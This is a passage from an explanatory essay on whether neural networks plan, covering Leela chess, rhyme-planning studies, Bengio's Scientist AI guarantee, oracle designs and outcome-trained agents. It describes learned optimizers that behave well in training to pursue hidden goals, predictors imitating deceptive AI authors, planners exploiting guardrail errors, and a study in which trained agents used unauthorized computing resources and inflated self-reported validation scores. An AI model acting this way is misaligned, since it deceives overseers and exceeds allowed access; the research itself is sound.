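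Leela may find the right continuation and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, decoded the move each layer would choose and found 8,648 puzzles that an intermediate layer solved but the final output got wrong. Leela still showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles, and a probe could predict the player's second move with up to 79 percent accuracy. Most solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers tended to replace these solutions with safer moves. When the researchers reduced the weight Leela gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles.

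When Sandmann and colleagues ran the kind of search that Leela had learned to imitate, it gave 93.1 percent of its visits to the correct move on average, so the training method did not encourage these mistakes. Leela had learned part of what the search does, along with a preference for safety that sometimes overrode it. Restoring the external search also recovered the missed solutions, given enough time.

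Leela plays to win from almost any position, which looks like goal pursuit, but it may have learned this from the searches it imitates. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied takes only the current board as input, so it can't carry a plan from one move to the next.

### Rhymes chosen before the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it, even though it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To analyse the model, the researchers replaced part of the network with a more interpretable substitute made up of 30 million features, many of which stand for a recognizable word or idea. Features for "rabbit"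 and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" affected the last word only when the researchers did it at the line break. The "rabbit" features also influenced earlier words, by making a comparison with "like" more probable. In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with an injected word in 70 percent of cases, usually after writing a line that led up to it. This is look-ahead, with two candidate words active at once, but nobody showed that the model searched by working out where each candidate would lead before choosing. The prompt supplied the goal of rhyming, and the experiments tracked that goal only to the end of the line.

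Rhyming by itself doesn't require such a plan. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) traced a simpler method in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Near the end of the second line, the model retrieves the sound it has to match from the end of the first. They therefore count something as a plan only if it causes the later word and also shapes the words before it to suit that word. Editing the rhyme changed the last word in about 40 percent of cases in the larger models. It also changed the words in between, but the new words didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach.

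Studies of other models disagree about whether the line break matters. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced one layer's activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. This worked well only in Gemma-3-27B, although probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of all three families tested. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to extend the Claude result to much smaller models that had learned only to predict text. One test on Gemma 2 2B replaced the activations in every layer.

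| Model | Edit at the line break | Lines ending in the new word or rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Inject a planned word | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Replace one layer's activations | 63% at the best layer |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Replace one layer's activations | Near zero |
| Gemma 2 2B | Replace every layer's activations | 0.9%, compared with 0.3% without the edit |

Size can't be the whole explanation, since the 70-billion-parameter model showed almost no effect. In Jacopin's other tests on Gemma 2 2B, injecting a word at the line break made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases, while the rhyme at the end stayed the same. He thinks his results limit where the Claude finding applies and doesn't claim they refute it.

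Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) are more positive in *What's the plan?*. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and report implicit planning at all sizes. The models included base models, which have learned only to predict text. Adding a suitable vector to the activations at the end of the first line changed the rhyme. In a second test, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, and the models still filled the gap with the original rhyme more often than expected by chance.

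The first result also fits the simpler method, because a model that looks back for the rhyme would find the edited sound. The second may partly reflect the topic. A first line ending in "night" makes a second line about the sky more likely, and "light" is then a natural ending even without a plan. But editing the rhyme could also change the words leading up to it. For example, Gemma2 9B wrote "bathed in a golden light" instead of "where true joy will sing".

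The evidence for planning is better over very short distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" correctly. Strengthening the features for the planned noun made "an" more likely in cases where a model had failed. This effect was much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so it wasn't just due to a direct association between "accountant" and "an".

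The evidence supports some look-ahead in pure predictors, mostly over short distances. The base models are the most direct test, because Claude 3.5 Haiku, a finished assistant, was trained to do more than predict text. Hanna and Ameisen suggest why training on prediction may do little to encourage planning further ahead. During training, the model always continues from the correct text, so if it wrongly predicts "a" instead of "an", it still predicts the next word from "an". A model that learns by reinforcement from its own output has to continue from its mistakes, which may encourage planning more strongly.

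### What inspecting the architecture can establish

The Sokoban network's architecture has convolutions, memory cells and an output layer. It has the same architecture before training, when it can't plan at all. The planner consists of particular weights learned in training, so an inspector who looked only for a search module would wrongly conclude that the trained network has no planner. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a ResNet, a standard design without recurrent memory.

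The architecture limits how much a network can compute before each output. Leela has 15 layers, and the Sokoban network passes through nine per step. But a network can spread its planning over several steps. The Sokoban network keeps its routes in memory and can gain time by pacing, and a language model can write down intermediate results and read them back.

A network's training history is a better guide to whether it is likely to plan. Training with rewards and training to imitate a planner both favor learning to plan. Training on ordinary text is weaker evidence of planning, but people often plan what they write, and a model can predict their words better by representing what comes later in the sentence.

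Certifying that a trained network has no planner would require examining its weights and activations, and current methods are much better at finding a plan than at ruling one out. Probes can falsely suggest a plan, since they found rhymes at the line break in models that didn't use them there. Other tools can miss a plan. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and don't know whether the model hadn't planned the others or their method had missed the plan. Jacopin's replacement test could have detected a change in as few as about 1.4 percent of lines, but it covers only one position in one small model.

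Rhyme may also be unusually easy to study. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that small transformers have distinct features for groups of rhyming words, but that a search for comparable groups in code and cooking found none. The models might still plan in those domains, but researchers can't use this method to locate a plan there.

A certificate would also have to state which ability it excludes. "No separate planning module" is true of the Sokoban network, Leela's network and Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though all three look ahead. Finding that a system does not search among alternatives would be more informative, but the system might still pursue a goal by other means. Testing for that requires observing the system in many situations, including ones where its usual behavior no longer leads to the outcome it seems to pursue.

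## Arguments over whether a general predictor without a planner is safe

Many AI safety researchers have hoped that a very capable predictor, often called an oracle, would be safe to use if it could be certified to contain no planner. An agent has reasons to acquire resources and to resist being switched off, because both make almost any goal easier to reach. A system that only estimates probabilities has no goal that either would serve.

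The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the most developed attempt to build an oracle of this kind, called Scientist AI, and founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compares such an oracle with the laws of physics, which determine what will happen without any preference about it. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ways a system can affect the world). They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

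Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the fullest version of the safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They don't think today's language models are safe predictors. Learning to continue human text may teach a model to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, and training on human approval rewards answers for their effect on the people who judge them. Either can produce implicit agency, the paper's term for goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified.

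### Facts and reported claims

The Scientist AI would learn from much the same text as a language model, but a program would first turn every record into a true statement. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward becomes the statement that the Society made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements would enter the data as plain facts.

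The predictor then learns to explain the records. When a record reports that someone claimed X, the explanation has to include a probability that X is true, along with other possible causes of the claim, such as the speaker's motives. Users can therefore ask how probable X is, whereas with an ordinary language model they can in effect only ask what somebody would write.

This works only if "X is true" keeps its meaning in subjects such as people's intentions, where the data contain far fewer verified statements than in mathematics, with its many proven theorems. The network might learn to treat "X is true" as "well-informed people would say X", and no record about intentions would reveal the mistake. This is an example of what researchers call eliciting latent knowledge, the general problem of getting a network to report what it has worked out when its trainers can't check the answers.

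Bengio and colleagues reply that a wrong reading would have to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements in every subject at once, so the right reading should be the simpler explanation. They consider the problem only partly solved, and Bengio said in his talk that he couldn't completely rule out a drift in meaning. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggested that a predictor that generalized poorly to such subjects would give probabilities far from 0 and 1, which would be a safe way to fail. But a network can be confidently wrong, and the proof that confident errors become rare assumes that the network approaches the ideal answers on the questions people will ask.

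### Training that ignores the effects of predictions

The ideal answers are those of the Bayesian posterior

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

which is the probability of a statement $y$ in context $x$, given a fixed dataset $D_n$ of $n$ records. The prior $P_0$ favours simple causal models of the world, much as Solomonoff's prior favours short programs. The training loss is zero only if the network gives exactly these probabilities. Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest because they depend on the prior and the data but not on what will happen once people hear them. An honest answer can still be wrong.

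The design's central rule is that training may not reward, penalize or select a predictor for the consequences of its answers. This excludes reinforcement learning on outcomes in the world. It also forbids developers from releasing several versions of the network and keeping the one whose forecasts turn out best, since a version could win by making the world easier to forecast. Bengio's extreme example, in the interview with 80,000 Hours, was an oracle that might try to get everyone killed to maximize its future accuracy, because a world without people is easier to predict. The results of a forecast may enter the data only as ordinary records for a later training run. Taken literally, the rule also stops a company from choosing its next version by how well the last one performed in use, which would be hard for any company to accept.

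Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. They consider ways of swapping possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same under every such swap.

In a simple example, a marker on a number line moves one step left or right at random, and the published forecast can shift the probability of a step to the right anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4. Swapping left and right gives a mirror image of this world, so an invariant predictor that pushes right at position 3 must push left equally hard at position −3. At position 0 it can't push either way, so it can't steer the marker to 5 from every starting point, which would require a push to the right at 0. The symmetry protects only against goals that the swap would change, so the predictor could still steer the marker towards 0.

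The paper proves that the exact posterior is invariant, but a trained network usually won't be, because its errors won't be symmetric. The training process must therefore treat a predictor and its mirror image alike.

### The scaffold and its guardrail

Any agency the complete system needs comes from a scaffold, which people can read and audit because it is ordinary code. One part of the scaffold, the guardrail, checks the predictor's answers before releasing them. It uses the predictor itself to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. (The log-odds of an event with probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.) If the increase reaches a threshold, the guardrail withholds the answer. For example, an answer that would raise the probability of harm from 0.1 to 0.2 percent increases the log-odds by about 0.69, so a threshold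 of 0.5 would block it.

Small increases can add up, though. Suppose each release adds 0.01 to the log-odds of a harm that starts with a probability of one in a million. After 1,000 releases the probability is about 2 percent, although no single release came close to the threshold. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit for the whole series. They have to assume that even a guardrail with a perfect predictor would stay within it.

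### The bound on dangerous predictors

The main theorem concerns the imperfect predictors produced during training as it approaches the posterior. A predictor counts as dangerous if, under the exact posterior, using it with its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm above the overall limit.

The theorem sorts all possible predictors into narrow loss bands, so that the predictors within a band have almost the same training loss. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network starts with random weights. Let $C$ be a factor by which training can multiply that share within a band, at most. Then, at every step of training,

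$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \cdot R.$$

If one predictor in a million is dangerous and $C$ is 100, the probability of ending up with a dangerous one is at most 1 in 10,000. If $C$ is a million, the bound is 1, so it rules nothing out. The bound holds because the probability that the network is dangerous is at most $C \cdot R$ within each band, so the average over the bands is also at most $C \cdot R$.

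The bands group predictors with similar losses because the rarity of dangerous predictors would not by itself show that training avoids them. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among networks with random weights, and training finds them anyway. Within a band, the question is only whether training favours dangerous predictors over others that are about equally accurate.

### Whether $R$ and $C$ are small

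Bengio and colleagues restrict the argument to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. In their example, the predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires 100 critical turns with each, so the predictor would have to underestimate the risk 10,000 times. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all of them is $10^{-20000}$. Bengio makes a similar argument about Go. If only one move in 100 is good and a win requires 100 good moves, random play succeeds with probability $10^{-200}$.

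The chatbot figure is so small because it assumes independence. The paper presents it as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't make that assumption. But a network uses the same weights to answer all 10,000 questions, so a single fault can affect every answer. If one predictor in 100 underestimated this kind of harm in all its answers, the share of dangerous predictors could be close to 1 percent.

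In an extreme case, a predictor that gives the same probability for everything would always estimate the increase in risk as zero, so a guardrail with any positive threshold would block nothing the chatbot said. Such a predictor is very inaccurate, so training would soon leave its band, but that band still counts toward $R$, which is the largest share in *any* band. An appendix to the paper gives a sharper bound that weights each band by the probability that the network is in it. This reduces the problem of bad early predictors, but an accurate network could still moderately and systematically underestimate harm. According to the appendix, dangerous predictors may be much less rare if harmful errors coincide with changes that barely affect the loss.

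The argument that $C$ is small is that the training rule uses no signal based on consequences, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident, through some feature the optimizer responds to, such as gradient size. This is plausible, but nobody can compute $C$ or $R$ directly. The paper proposes searching for dangerous predictors within a narrow range of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that $R$ is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

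| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most $C \cdot R$ | Proved, if a finite $C$ exists |
| $R$ is small | Argued informally, not established for any specific harm |
| $C$ is small | Argued informally |
| The hypotheses include a correct causal model of the world | Assumed |
| The network approaches the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
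| A perfect predictor's guardrail keeps the total risk within the limit | Assumed |

The theorem measures danger by the posterior, not by the truth, so it gives no protection against a hazard that the data don't reveal. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also lists deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes and the safety of larger agents built on the predictor as outside its argument.

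The evidence so far is theoretical. Bengio and colleagues give only a list of requirements for the program that converts the text, and they report no experiments. The guarantee requires training a network from scratch. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that fine-tuning an existing model would be a cheaper first test but would lose the guarantee.

### Forecasts that alter what they predict

Suppose savers believe a published forecast of the probability that their bank will fail. If the forecast is below 0.5, they leave their money where it is, and the bank fails with probability 0.1. If the forecast is above 0.5, they rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails with probability 0.99. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.99 would therefore both be correct, but publishing 0.99 would cause a run that makes the bank almost certain to fail.

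Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study such cases in *Performative Prediction*. They distinguish a stable forecast, which is the best one for the world it brings about, from an optimal forecast, which has the lowest error when each forecast is scored in the world it brings about. Both bank forecasts are stable. The expected squared error of a correct forecast is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 for the calm forecast and about 0.01 for the bank run. A system that learned to minimize its error after publication would therefore favour forecasting the run. Its training would have selected a forecast for its effect on the world, even though nobody had given it a planner.

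Retraining on the results doesn't always have this effect. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if the model's effect on the data is weak enough and the loss function is well behaved. For example, if the true probability is 0.1 plus half the forecast, a forecast of 0.6 makes the probability 0.4. Forecasting 0.4 next makes it 0.3, and the sequence approaches 0.2. Savers respond too abruptly for this result to apply, so the first forecast determines which of the two outcomes retraining settles on.

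Bengio and colleagues treat publication as an intervention, as AIXI's world model treats actions. For each possible forecast $q$, the predictor estimates the probability of failure if the scaffold publishes $q$. This question has one answer. The scaffold then looks for a forecast that remains correct after publication,

$$q = Q(y \mid x,\, \mathrm{do}(\text{publish } q)),$$

where $Q$ is the predictor's estimate. If there are several, it chooses among them by an explicit rule, such as the lowest predicted harm, and so publishes 0.1 for the bank.

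The system still chooses between two futures, but it now does so in code that people can inspect. An acceptable rule may be harder to write for an election than for the bank. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio describes an election in which voters follow whatever the AI forecasts. A forecast for either candidate would come true, and a rule against harm may not determine who should win.

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke (2017) had proposed a different solution in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. Their counterfactual oracle does maximize a reward, but it can't gain anything by influencing its readers. A random device occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and the oracle earns a reward for accuracy only when this happens. If the device hides 1 percent of the answers, the expected reward is

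$$0.01 \times \mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy} \mid \text{nobody reads the answer}].$$

This expression doesn't include an answer's effect on its readers, so the best answer is a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it.

Such a forecast is useful as a warning. If the oracle predicts that the bank would fail without a published forecast, the government can step in, and it doesn't matter that the prediction then turns out wrong. The oracle is less useful when people want to know what will happen after they follow its advice. It also learns from only one question in 100, and people have to go without the answer each time. The design also assumes that the oracle maximizes its reward on each question separately. If it also tried to maximize rewards on later questions, it would have an incentive to use the answers people do read to make those questions easier.

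### Planners among a predictor's hypotheses

Solomonoff's predictor has no goal and no planner, but its hypotheses include every program, some of which simulate worlds in which intelligent beings evolve. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* (2016) that such beings could be a danger. They might work out that someone is using the universal prior to make important decisions, and make their world's output match the real data. Their program would then keep its weight as a hypothesis until they changed the output when it suited them.

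Such a program could outweigh the correct one because it might be shorter. The correct program has to contain the laws of physics and also specify where in the universe the data come from, which may take many bits. The simulated beings could focus on the data streams that are likely to matter for decisions, so their program might not have to specify the location in full. If it were 20 bits shorter than the correct program, it would have about a million times the weight.

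Solomonoff's bound on the total error still holds, but it doesn't limit when errors occur, and a single false answer about whether a reactor design is safe could be disastrous.

One reply is that no real predictor can simulate entire worlds, and that a prior penalizing slow programs would give such simulations little weight. Christiano's scenario is therefore unlikely to describe current networks, but it remains an objection to the idea that a predictor without a planner is safe by definition.

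Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself. If the evidence favoured a hidden malicious agent, users could find it in the predictor's explanations. The predictor would also assign a higher probability to harm, which would make the guardrail more cautious. This answers the worry about a hypothesis that explicitly describes its malicious agent. Christiano's case is more difficult because the beings in it would make their hypothesis predict that everything is fine.

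A more cautious guardrail could help. An earlier paper by Bengio and others, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2025), describes one that uses the highest probability of harm given by any theory that the data leave reasonably probable. If three such theories give 0.001, 0.01 and 0.2, the guardrail uses 0.2, so a theory that understates the danger can't lower the estimate below the true risk as long as the true theory is still in the set. The paper proves that, with high probability, the true risk never exceeds this maximum.

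*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an independent critique, accepts the proof but questions its main condition, that the system's hypotheses include the true theory. For a general-purpose system, checking this condition would mean checking that its model of the world is adequate, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to provide. The 2026 paper makes a similar assumption when it argues that the predictor is accurate, and defends that assumption by citing the expressive power of language, mathematics and code.

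A guardrail can also be too cautious to be useful. If the true theory had only a millionth of the leading theory's weight, as in the 20-bit example, the guardrail would have to account for theories that improbable. Almost any useful action is dangerous under at least one such theory, so the guardrail would block nearly everything.

### Planners that training creates

A planner could also arise within the network's weights. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and others, describes how a trained network might become an optimizer with its own goal, and might behave well in training because this helps it pursue that goal later. Such a predictor would give accurate forecasts until a false one served its goal. The Sokoban and chess networks show that training can produce internal planning, though neither is evidence of a hidden goal.

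Planning within a predictor isn't necessarily dangerous. To predict a strong chess player's next move, a network may have to search for good moves, in which case the search is just part of making the forecast. The danger is a network that chooses its forecasts for the effects they will have. Researchers who find a search process in a network therefore still have to establish what the network uses it for.

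Bengio and colleagues argue that their theorem applies wherever the danger comes from, because a hidden optimizer can cause harm only through answers that differ from the posterior's, and training penalizes those answers like any other errors. They also require that safety questions make up a minimum share of training and that the predictor keep no memory between questions.

The penalty depends on how often the relevant questions appear in training. As with Li and Teng's rare tasks, a network could answer accurately in every situation that training covers and go wrong only after some event that almost never appears in the training questions. The network doesn't need memory to do this, because it could recognize the event from the question each time. Its loss would be almost the same as a good network's. Whether training produces such a network depends on the values of $C$ and $R$ in the most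 accurate bands. These bands are also the hardest to study, because a network with random weights almost never falls into one.

### Predicting what a dangerous author would write

A text predictor can do harm just by being accurate. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) examine using a language model purely as a predictor, by giving it a context, such as the title page of an outstanding paper on AI safety, whose most likely continuation is useful. Their main worry is that the most likely author of a sufficiently impressive paper may be an advanced AI system with bad goals. An accurate predictor would then write what that system would write, including any deception.

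Suppose that AI systems write 1 percent of the papers in the period that the context describes. If people and AI systems are equally likely to write a paper of ordinary quality, the probability that an AI system wrote a given ordinary paper is 1 percent. Now suppose that one AI paper in 100 reaches some very high standard, compared with one human paper in a million. The probability that an AI system wrote a paper of this standard is then

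$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.01}{0.01 \times 0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.000001} \approx 0.99.$$

The better the work users request, the more likely the model is to imitate an AI system. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking for work only somewhat beyond what people can do, and describing circumstances in which advanced AI is unlikely to exist. The first remedy limits how useful the predictor can be, and the second depends on the model treating an unusual description as true when a simpler explanation may be that somebody made it up.

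The Scientist AI reduces this problem by estimating whether a statement is true instead of continuing a text. It treats a dangerous author's recommendation of a plan as a claim, and users can ask how likely the plan is to work and what harm it would do. But someone or something still has to propose the plan. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of the 2025 proposal, objects that a request for a cure for cancer could produce a plan that includes building an AI agent. In the 2026 design, the guardrail should catch such a plan if the predictor estimates its risks correctly. The theorem doesn't cover the search for plans, which takes place outside the predictor.

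### Learning causes without acting

The same critique argues that the Scientist AI would be a poor scientist. Correlations in the data usually fit several causal explanations, and a system that can't experiment can't tell which is right unless it starts with causal assumptions. Systems that can explore would therefore overtake it.

The claim that learning what causes what requires acting oneself is too strong. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio replied that a predictor can learn from records of what others did and what happened next, which is a good reply where the records include proper experiments. In a randomized drug trial, chance determines who gets the drug, so a difference in recovery between the groups is evidence about the drug's effect even for someone who only reads the results.

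The critique is right that records cover only what somebody has tested. A predictor trained on the records of an agent that never pulled lever R could predict R's effects no better than that agent could. Bengio plans to have the predictor estimate how much each possible experiment would reveal, while the guardrail blocks harmful ones. The predictor would stay passive, but the complete system would explore, and its usefulness and risks would depend on how it chose experiments.

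### Adding a planner to a safe predictor

Anyone with access to the Scientist AI's predictor could turn it into an agent by asking it how likely a goal is under each available action, then taking the action that makes the goal most likely. As with AIQI's return predictor, a single comparison of the predictions is enough. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* points out that no theorem about training can prove that nobody will do this, and concludes that preventing it is a matter of governance.

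Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the demand is for agents, and that he intends to turn the predictor into one by asking it this kind of question. He expects trouble if the agent's planner learns separately from its guardrail, because the planner could then find actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates, just as the planners in earlier experiments found mistakes in their world models. He proposes using one network for both and training the planner to avoid actions the guardrail is uncertain about. This requires the network to recognize where its estimates are unreliable.

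The 2026 theorem doesn't cover such an agent. The agent's scaffold would choose actions for their predicted consequences, which the design allows if the criteria are explicit. But developers usually improve an agent by training it on the results of its own actions, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that training the predictor this way would bring back the selection for consequences that their design is meant to exclude.

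## What happened when language predictors were turned into agents

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested a way to benefit from a planner without letting it act. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. He called such a system a tool AI and criticized the Singularity Institute, a research group focused on AI risk, for neglecting the idea. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints this part of his critique.

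*Tools versus agents* quotes his definition, in which a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximize some quantity. The tool then explains the calculation to its user, while the agent carries out the action. Asked to prevent human suffering, either might come up with a plan to kill everyone or a plan to cure all diseases. A tool's user has the chance to reject the first plan.

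A tool AI contains a planner, unlike the predictor in Bengio's Scientist AI. It lacks only the last step, carrying out the plan. Karnofsky thought a programmer could easily separate that step from the rest in most existing software, and he expected the same of future general systems.

### Two replies to the tool proposal

Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a short program that predicts the outcome of every possible action, computes how well each outcome serves the user, and reports the best action. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that this sketch doesn't explain how the program determines what the user wants, predicts consequences, finds a good plan without trying every action, or explains the plan to the user. An agent would also need to do the first three, so building a safe tool requires much of the same work as building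 a safe agent.

The fourth part is harder than it looks because the program has to choose among possible explanations. Yudkowsky borrows an example in which the program aims to leave the user with accurate beliefs and a cheap solution. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that death is certain and near, and predicts that the patient will respond by committing suicide, which would get rid of the disease at no cost. If the program instead chose explanations only for their outcomes, it might tell users something false that made them act well.

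Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software normally gives advice. Computers reallocate memory without the user's approval, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People overlook programs like these and notice the ones that require their input.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen predicted that agents would outcompete tools for two reasons, the first of which is economic. If a person's approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. In tournaments that paired human players with chess programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games.

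Gwern's second argument is that agents can be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute or when to consult a database will often learn and predict better than one that can't, and choosing well is itself a decision problem. Gwern adds that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, because an agent can always limit itself to answering questions. This assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. It also concerns only performance, so it gives no reason to think the agent would be as safe as the tool.

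### From predicted text to commands

Pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$-\sum_t \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

on a huge collection of text. The loss depends only on how much probability the model gave to each word that people actually wrote. No result in the world affects it. Yet text contains accounts of what people did and why, so a model can learn to continue them in character. Gwern had regarded the danger of planners arising inside tools as mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model from 2020, turned out to imitate agents well after nothing but this kind of training.

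A scaffold is a program that turns a language model's imitation into action by running the commands the model writes. It sends the model a text containing a goal, a list of commands and a record of everything so far. The model continues the text with a command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the record and sends the longer text back. This repeats until the model writes that the task is complete. AutoGPT, an open-source program released in 2023, made such loops popular.

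The loop in this code adds memory, tools and repetition, but it never takes a maximum over actions. The model's probability for the next command, $p_\theta(a \mid h)$, serves as the policy. Any comparison between courses of action must happen inside the network or in the text the model writes as it works.

The first agents built from language models could act but rarely succeeded. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, early language models could answer individual prompts but couldn't carry out complex tasks. Small error rates compound when an agent has a long task or many sub-goals. If one mistake ruins the task, the chance of finishing falls to about half after 69 steps at 99 percent reliability per step, and after 693 steps at 99.9 percent. An agent that notices and fixes its own mistakes can complete even longer tasks.

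On tasks such as repairing a program and running its tests, a model with no scaffold trivially fails, because no computer executes its output. Comparing one scaffold with another is a more informative way to measure how much a scaffold adds. Some indirect evidence comes from METR (2026), in which the nonprofit AI evaluator METR remeasured a range of models after changing its evaluation infrastructure and enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The estimates moved mainly because of the new tasks and random noise, and the infrastructure accounted for a relatively small share of the change. That fits the view that a model needs some loop to act but that the details of the loop matter less than the model. However, evaluation infrastructure includes more than the scaffold, so the test doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect.

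### Training on outcomes

After pretraining, developers train models by reinforcement learning. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, distinguishes three kinds of this training. In the first, the model writes a chain of thought before answering questions whose answers a program can check. In the second, agentic training, it uses software tools or interacts with people to complete tasks. In the third, alignment training, it is rewarded for behaviour that human raters approve of, or that another model predicts they would approve of.

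The basic method is simple. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a reward $R$, and training moves the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Bigr],$$

which makes every step of a well-rewarded attempt more probable. In practice developers usually subtract an average from $R$, so that steps in worse attempts become less probable.

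The same function $p_\theta$ that pretraining fitted to human text is now used to choose actions. Suppose that in some situation 70 percent of programmers edit the code at once and 30 percent run the tests first, and that running the tests first works much better. A perfect predictor gives these two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, for an average loss of 0.61. After outcome training, the model might run the tests first 95 percent of the time. It would then program better but predict human programmers less accurately, with an average loss of 2.11 on the same human data.

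*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) compares models before and after training on task rewards. In one task, an agent could do more work by using computing resources without authorization. Training increased the amount of verified work whether or not extra resources were allowed. But where they weren't allowed, it also sharply increased unauthorized use that got more work done. In a second task, which involved repairs, the reward depended on the agent's own validation reports. The reported score rose almost to the maximum while actual progress on the repairs declined.

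Many of these violations had already occurred before outcome training, and the training made them more frequent. On some tasks, violations appeared only after training, though a rare behaviour could have gone unseen in the 48 attempts made in each condition. Outcome training therefore selects from what the model could already do, and probably also produces some behaviour that was previously absent or very rare.

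Reinforcement learning also improves systems that never act on the world. Models that only answer mathematics questions are clearly tools, but reinforcement learning made them much better because each line of a chain of thought is a choice about what to compute next. The best tools now come from a method for training agents, which supports Gwern's second argument.

### How long a task an agent can finish

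METR measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, times them, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The first three figures in the table below come from a review on the blog emptysqua.re of METR's first study. The next two come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article on METR's update of November 2026.

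| Model | Length of task it can complete |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 minutes |
| o3 | Nearly 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a work week |

The horizon grew from two seconds to 40 hours, a factor of 72,000 or about 16 doublings. It doubled roughly every seven months in the first study and now doubles about every 3.6 months. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, expected the longest horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Estimates for long horizons are imprecise because METR has few long tasks and often has to guess how long people would need to complete them. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

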